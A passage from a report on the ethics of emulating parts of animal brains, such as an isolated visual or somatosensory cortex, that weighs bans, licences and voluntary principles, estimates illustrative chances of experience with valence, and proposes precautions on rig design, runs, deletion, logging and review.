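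The simplest proposal comes from the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) describes the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and suggests judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. BioEdge reports that he thinks researchers should assume an emulation may have any mental property its original has, and treat it accordingly. In a talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), he argued that if an experiment is too painful to do on an animal, it may be too painful to do on an emulation. He thinks we should be cautious because we can't know whether the emulation is just numbers in a computer.

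The original of a whole-mouse emulation is obviously the mouse, but the original of an emulated visual cortex could be the mouse, the visual cortex inside a living mouse, or a piece of cortex that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain. If the original is the mouse, the laboratory should protect the emulation from pain and hunger, although the emulation has no obvious way to feel either. If the original is disconnected cortex, the laboratory might have no obligations to the emulation, since living cortex in that condition shows the slow waves of deep sleep.

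Cortex inside a living mouse is the most sensible comparison, because researchers design the test rig's artificial signals to keep the model in a similar state. This comparison is an interpretation of Sandberg's principle, which does not specify it. The laboratory would then assume that the emulation might have visual experiences, but not that it might feel pain. An affective sentientist could run it without limits, while someone who thinks all experience matters would want some.

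Sandberg also has very accurate models in mind. Cision's *Can software suffer?* quotes him describing an emulation whose internal causal structure is essentially the same as the original brain's. No current model of the cortex is that accurate, so the analogy with living tissue is weaker for today's models than for the ones researchers hope to build.

### Bans, licences and voluntary principles

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go much further. His paper *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" synthetic phenomenology, meaning conscious experience in artificial systems. He argues that we should never risk increasing total suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could increase it enormously and irreversibly, and nobody can calculate the risk without better theories of consciousness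 and suffering.

A laboratory that emulates the visual cortex to study vision isn't trying to create consciousness, and whether it knowingly risks doing so depends on what its researchers believe. A researcher who took Lamme's theory seriously might have to stop, while a colleague who had never heard of it could keep running the same program. Birch criticises the word "knowingly" in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), pointing out that a drunk driver is reckless even if he believes he is driving safely.

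Metzinger's own account of suffering gives a reason to exempt the visual cortex. He thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
- Some of its states represent something as bad for it.
- It experiences these states as simply real, and can't distance itself from them by recognising them as representations.

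An isolated visual cortex might meet the first and last conditions, but it has no body or self to model and no obvious way to represent anything as bad for it. The wording of the ban might therefore cover the emulation even though Metzinger's reason for it doesn't apply. He expects research to refine the ban, possibly before 2050, and an exemption for isolated visual areas would be a sensible refinement. The somatosensory cortex is a harder case because it contains a map of the body. Metzinger thinks a robot with the right kind of body model would experience as its own any bad state that became part of that model.

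Birch prefers precautions in proportion to the risk. He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Being unable to rule out sentience is not enough, because at present every system would meet that standard.

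Birch would count an emulation of a whole insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it behaved in the ways that make the living animal one. An isolated visual cortex has no behaviour to assess, and nobody knows what would make its experiences unpleasant, so it probably isn't a sentience candidate. It could be what Birch calls an "investigation priority", a system that doesn't yet qualify as a candidate but that further research might plausibly show to be one.

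Making the background signals more realistic could turn the same model of the visual cortex into a sentience candidate. Under Birch's rule for organoids, an organoid is a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. If we extend the rule to emulations, steady random spikes wouldn't count, because they keep the neurons excitable without producing those cycles, but an emulated brainstem might.

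Birch also proposes licences for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating artificial sentience candidates. Licensed companies would have to sign up to a code of good practice. He suggests that the code require a written rationale, an assessment by an independent panel, openness about the number and type of systems, and immediate publication of any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals. A laboratory that emulated only a visual cortex could easily meet the first three requirements if the code covered it, but it would have no behaviour to publish and would need to report something about the emulation's internal activity instead.

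*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) proposes five principles for organisations to adopt voluntarily, even if they aren't trying to create consciousness. They cover research aims, the development of systems that might be conscious, gradual progress, knowledge sharing and public communication. Under these principles, a laboratory emulating a visual cortex would run few copies for short periods and consult outside experts before adding features that made experience more likely. If the researchers came to believe they had created a conscious system by accident, they should generally pause.

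Butlin and Lappas think researchers should usually share their results, but should withhold the full technical details of a system they believe is conscious if others might copy and mistreat it. Researchers should also admit uncertainty in public. A press release would be misleading if it announced the first program that can see, or stated that a program can't possibly have experiences.

Butlin and Lappas reject Metzinger's ban because research could identify conditions that consciousness requires, which would help engineers avoid creating it. They add that companies might create conscious systems by accident if nobody studied the question. Research on an isolated emulation would offer less of this benefit, because the emulation can't give the reports researchers would need to test a theory of consciousness. The case for allowing such research depends more on what the emulation can teach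 us about vision and whether it can replace animals.

### An example with probabilities

How much precaution is reasonable depends partly on how likely the emulation is to have experiences that feel good or bad. Consider an emulated somatosensory cortex that receives the signals a burned hand would send. The probabilities below are purely illustrative:

- There is a 0.1 chance that Lamme is right that local recurrence is sufficient for experience in an otherwise normal brain.
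- If he is right, there is a 0.2 chance that isolation doesn't prevent the experience, because the rig replaces whatever the missing areas contributed.
- If isolation doesn't prevent it, there is a 0.5 chance that a computer emulation preserves it.
- If the emulation has an experience, there is a 0.1 chance that the experience has valence.

The chance of an experience with valence is then:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001

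The product of the four factors is 1 in 1,000. They don't have to be independent, because each one after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. But a complete estimate would also add the chance that Lamme is wrong and the emulation has experiences for some other reason. Most rival theories would add very little, though integrated information theory might add more if the emulation ran on neuromorphic hardware.

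The total is very sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Factor | Low value | Resulting chance | High value | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory is true | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Isolation doesn't defeat it | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Emulation preserves experience | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9 | 0.0018 |
| Experience has valence | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

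The chance is 1 in a million if all four factors take their low values and about 4 percent, roughly 40,000 times higher, if they all take their high values. A reasonable person could hold either set of views, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 is too uncertain to base a policy on.

A comparison between rigs is more reliable because the rigs share some of the factors. The next table uses the chances of valence from the earlier comparison of three emulations. It also gives the rig with an insula and amygdala a slightly higher chance of surviving isolation, because these areas could use the sensory signals.

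| Rig | Theory | Isolation | Emulation | Valence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex shown photographs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Somatosensory cortex sent injury signals | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Somatosensory cortex joined to insula and amygdala, sent injury signals | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.005 |

Suppose someone reads a new criticism of Lamme and lowers the first factor from 0.1 to 0.02. Every product falls to a fifth of its value, but the joined rig is still 25 times as likely as the visual cortex to have an experience with valence. Doubts about computer emulation also lower every product by the same proportion if all three models have the same level of detail.

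Changing the other two factors could reverse the order, but they would have to change a lot. With the other figures unchanged, the visual cortex would rank above the joined rig only if more than half of its possible experiences had valence, which few people would expect of a model shown photographs. So a laboratory can be fairly confident about which rig needs the most care even if it has no idea how likely any of them is to suffer.

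The order of the rigs is less certain for some pairs than for others. On Lamme's theory, a closed-loop rig is a much better candidate for experience than one that plays back recorded feedback, but on Mitelut's view the two would have the same experience.

### Whether one disputed theory justifies precautions

A critic could object that these chances are too small, and too dependent on one disputed theory, to justify slowing useful research. Butlin and Lappas warn that efforts to protect systems that don't matter morally could waste money and political energy, and Birch worries about distracting people from animals that really are sentient.

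The objection is especially serious for emulations because they might replace animal experiments. Researchers who work with animals already follow the "three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less harm. An emulated visual cortex is an attempt to do the first. If new rules made it too much trouble to run, some researchers would go back to using mice, and very few people doubt that mice can suffer.

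Suppose an experiment on a living mouse has a 0.9 chance of causing suffering. At a chance of 0.001 per run, it would take 900 runs of the somatosensory rig to match the expected harm to one mouse, and at the visual cortex's figure it would take 4,500. This comparison tends to overstate the harm from the rigs, because it assumes that any experience with valence would be unpleasant and as bad as the mouse's suffering. A rule that prevented a few hundred runs but led to the death of one more mouse would therefore probably do more harm than good.

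However, a laboratory can easily run an emulation thousands of times, and emulations don't fully replace animals. Wang's digital twin and the MICrONS map both depended on experiments with living mice, and future models will need more recordings to check their predictions. Emulation compares best with animal experiments when many laboratories reuse one model, because they all benefit from the animals used to build it.

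The objection also works better against bans than against precautions that require little effort. Birch thinks a precaution is disproportionate if another acceptable measure would reduce the risk enough while causing less harm. A ban on emulated visual cortices would therefore be disproportionate if a few limits on how researchers ran them would reduce the risk enough. Asking a laboratory to keep a record of its runs would clearly be proportionate, even if the chance of experience were very low.

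Metzinger could reply that small chances add up to a large risk when people can copy a system without limit, and that an industry is hard to stop once it exists. This argument is strong when applied to AI products that companies might sell to millions of customers, but weaker when applied to a visual cortex in a laboratory. Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems, so the number of copies should remain fairly small, and researchers could stop running them at any time. The lack of commercial value also reduces the economic loss from a ban, but not the loss to science or to animals that emulations could have replaced.

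Birch also argues that rules should anticipate where the technology is likely to go. This suits emulations well, because the first isolated visual cortex may need almost no protection, but its builders could add an emotional system a few years later. It would be easier to agree on limits before anyone had spent years building that version.

### Choices in building and running a rig

Many of a laboratory's decisions affect whether its emulation could have experiences and how much experience it would have. The suggestions below are this report's own analysis except where a source is cited.

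#### Areas and loops

Premise 1, that local recurrence is sufficient for experience, makes it important which areas researchers emulate. Butlin and Lappas recommend adding only the capabilities that a system's purpose requires. Researchers who want to study how neurons respond to slanted lines could use V1 alone, which is a weak candidate for experience. But studying how feedback fills in a surface also requires the visual areas connected to V1.

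Areas that might give an experience valence are easier to leave out, since a study of shape or colour rarely needs an insula or amygdala. Random spikes can also replace much of the input from a brainstem, so the laboratory would avoid adding a structure that might be part of the basis of experience or make pain feel bad. The emulation would be somewhat less realistic, because random spikes don't vary with arousal as signals from a real brainstem do. A laboratory studying sleep or attention would probably have to include an emulated brainstem and take more care in other ways.

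Premise 1 also gives researchers a reason to open the loops when an experiment doesn't need them. If Lamme is right, playing back recorded feedback avoids experience while keeping every neuron's activity the same. But researchers first have to run the closed-loop rig to make the recording. During playback, they also can't see how the feedback responds to changes, which is often the reason for building an emulation. If they only want to examine the original activity again, they can look at the recording without running either rig.

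#### Simulated injury signals

Injury signals matter because any experience they produced could be unpleasant, whichever theory of consciousness is correct. A laboratory studying how the somatosensory cortex locates a touch can give the emulation signals from a light touch instead of a burn. This does not weaken the research unless the study is about pain.

Replacing animals would also do the most good in studies of pain. A complete ban on giving emulations injury signals could lead researchers to keep hurting mice to answer questions an emulation might have answered. A better approach is to start with the somatosensory cortex alone and add the insula or amygdala only if the question requires it. In the illustrative figures, leaving out those two regions makes an experience with valence five times less likely. Without them, researchers couldn't study why pain is unpleasant, but they could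 still study how the brain represents its location and strength.

If researchers include the insula, they could replace its missing signals from the body with recordings from a calm, healthy animal, which would be safer than random spikes. But making those recordings might involve surgery on an animal.

#### Length and number of runs

Butlin and Lappas suggest running fewer copies of a system for less total time. If all three premises are true, this matters because more running would mean more experience. Metzinger proposes counting the moments in which a system experiences a bad state as its own, though he thinks their intensity matters too. Nobody could count such moments in an isolated emulation, so simulated time is the best available substitute.

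An experiment may only need to run the model briefly. The local recurrence Lamme describes occurs within about 200 milliseconds of an image appearing, so half a second per trial is enough to observe it, and a hundred trials would take 50 seconds of simulated time. If the researchers then left the model running overnight at the speed of a real brain, it would simulate 12 hours of background activity, more than 800 times as much as the experiment needed. Even a model that ran 32 times more slowly would simulate about 22 minutes. Stopping the model when nobody is using its output is therefore probably the easiest way to reduce the amount of experience it might have.

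Cutting the number of trials makes small effects harder to detect, because researchers need to average many runs to reduce the error from background noise. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the random error in the average, so going from 25 runs to 100 may be worthwhile when going from 2,500 to 10,000 is not. Researchers could decide in advance how precise the result has to be and stop when they reach that precision.

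More runs don't make it much more likely that the laboratory will create an experience at all, because the runs all depend on the same assumptions about consciousness. If one run has a 0.001 chance of having an experience with valence, there is still roughly a 99.9 percent chance that none of thousands of similar runs would have one. In the other 0.1 percent of cases, nearly all of them might, so the number of runs still affects how many such experiences the laboratory could create.

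If researchers restart an emulation from the same state with the same pictures and random numbers, every neuron will do exactly what it did before. If the emulation has bad experiences, a thousand such runs could be a thousand times as bad as one, or no worse. The physicist Adrian Kent raises the same question in *Replication Ethics* (2019), where he asks whether running the same conscious human life many times is many times as valuable as running it once, or only about equally valuable because it is still one life. The laboratory can avoid the question by saving the results of the first run instead of repeating it.

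#### Pausing, copying and deletion

Butlin and Lappas ask what it would mean morally to turn off a conscious AI system temporarily, or to copy it and run both versions. Pausing the emulated visual cortex seems harmless and requires only enough storage to save its complete state. If researchers later resume from that state, the neurons continue as they would have without the pause. Even if an isolated visual cortex could notice things, it wouldn't notice the gap. On Lamme's theory, there would also be no experience during the pause, because no signals would be travelling back and forth.

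The same reasoning suggests that a stored copy doesn't need protection. A laboratory could store a thousand files without creating any experience, but running them all would create a thousand separate sets of loops. Premise 3 makes this a concern, since living cortex can't be copied in this way.

Deletion is most troubling for whole emulated brains, which could lose their memories and plans. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes a milder case, in which an emulation destroyed and then restored from a backup would lose only its memories since the backup. He calls this a "partial death". A visual cortex with fixed connections wouldn't lose even that much, because it forms no lasting memories. If its connections could change, deleting it would erase what it had learned about the pictures it had seen.

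The laboratory could keep one copy of each version anyway. This would satisfy someone who thought deletion might be a loss and let other researchers check the results. Requiring the laboratory to keep every copy, or to keep running them, would be hard to justify and much more expensive. The emulation has no plans that deletion would frustrate, and running it longer would add to whatever risk there was.

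#### What to log

Birch wants organisations to disclose how many artificial sentience candidates they produce and of what type. A useful log for an isolated emulation would also record which areas it contained, which loops were closed, what signals it received, how the researchers produced its background activity, and how long it ran. If neuroscientists later discovered that experience required a particular loop or kind of background activity, they could use the logs to identify which past runs had included it.

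Premise 2 gives a reason to log the model's activity as well. Researchers could record whether V1 responded differently to a figure and its background, whether this depended on feedback, and whether the model fell into slow waves or something like a seizure. These checks would replace the behavioural signs that Birch wants companies to publish, and would also show whether the model was working properly.

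Recording the spikes needn't take much space. Suppose the 231,000 neurons of the Allen Institute's V1 model each fire 5 times a second, and the computer uses 8 bytes to store which neuron fired and when:

231,000 × 5 × 8 bytes = about 9.2 megabytes per second of simulated time

An hour of spike data would take up about 33 gigabytes. Storing every neuron's voltage once a millisecond, at 4 bytes per value, would take up 100 times as much. A laboratory could log all spikes routinely and save voltages only for selected runs, but it might have to repeat a run if it later needed a voltage it hadn't saved.

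#### When to seek review

Researchers who have spent years building a model aren't well placed to judge whether it needs protection. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. Britain's rules for animal research offer one design. *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that every project involving experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence, and the application must assess harms and benefits. The researchers and the establishment need licences too, and each establishment has its own ethical review body.

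Requiring all of this for an emulation of V1 would be excessive. The ranking of rigs suggests a graded system instead:

| Rig or change | Suggested review |
|---|---|
| V1 alone, or a network that only predicts responses | None beyond the ordinary log |
| Connected visual areas with closed loops | A short written rationale, read by someone outside the laboratory |
| An emulated brainstem, or injury signals sent to an isolated somatosensory cortex | Review by a panel that includes experts on consciousness and animal welfare |
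| Injury signals sent to a rig with an insula or amygdala | Full review of harms and benefits before the first run |

The first two levels would take a few hours of work. A panel review might take weeks, which is a burden for a small team, but very few projects would need one. The panel could approve a series of similar experiments together and keep unpublished designs confidential, as the panels that oversee animal research already do.

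These levels depend on what a rig contains and what researchers do to it, not on how many neurons it has. A very large visual cortex could stay at the second level, while a small rig with an amygdala and a simulated burn would be at the fourth. A laboratory should ask for a new review when it adds one of these features to an approved model, since a few lines of code could turn a study of touch into a study of pain.
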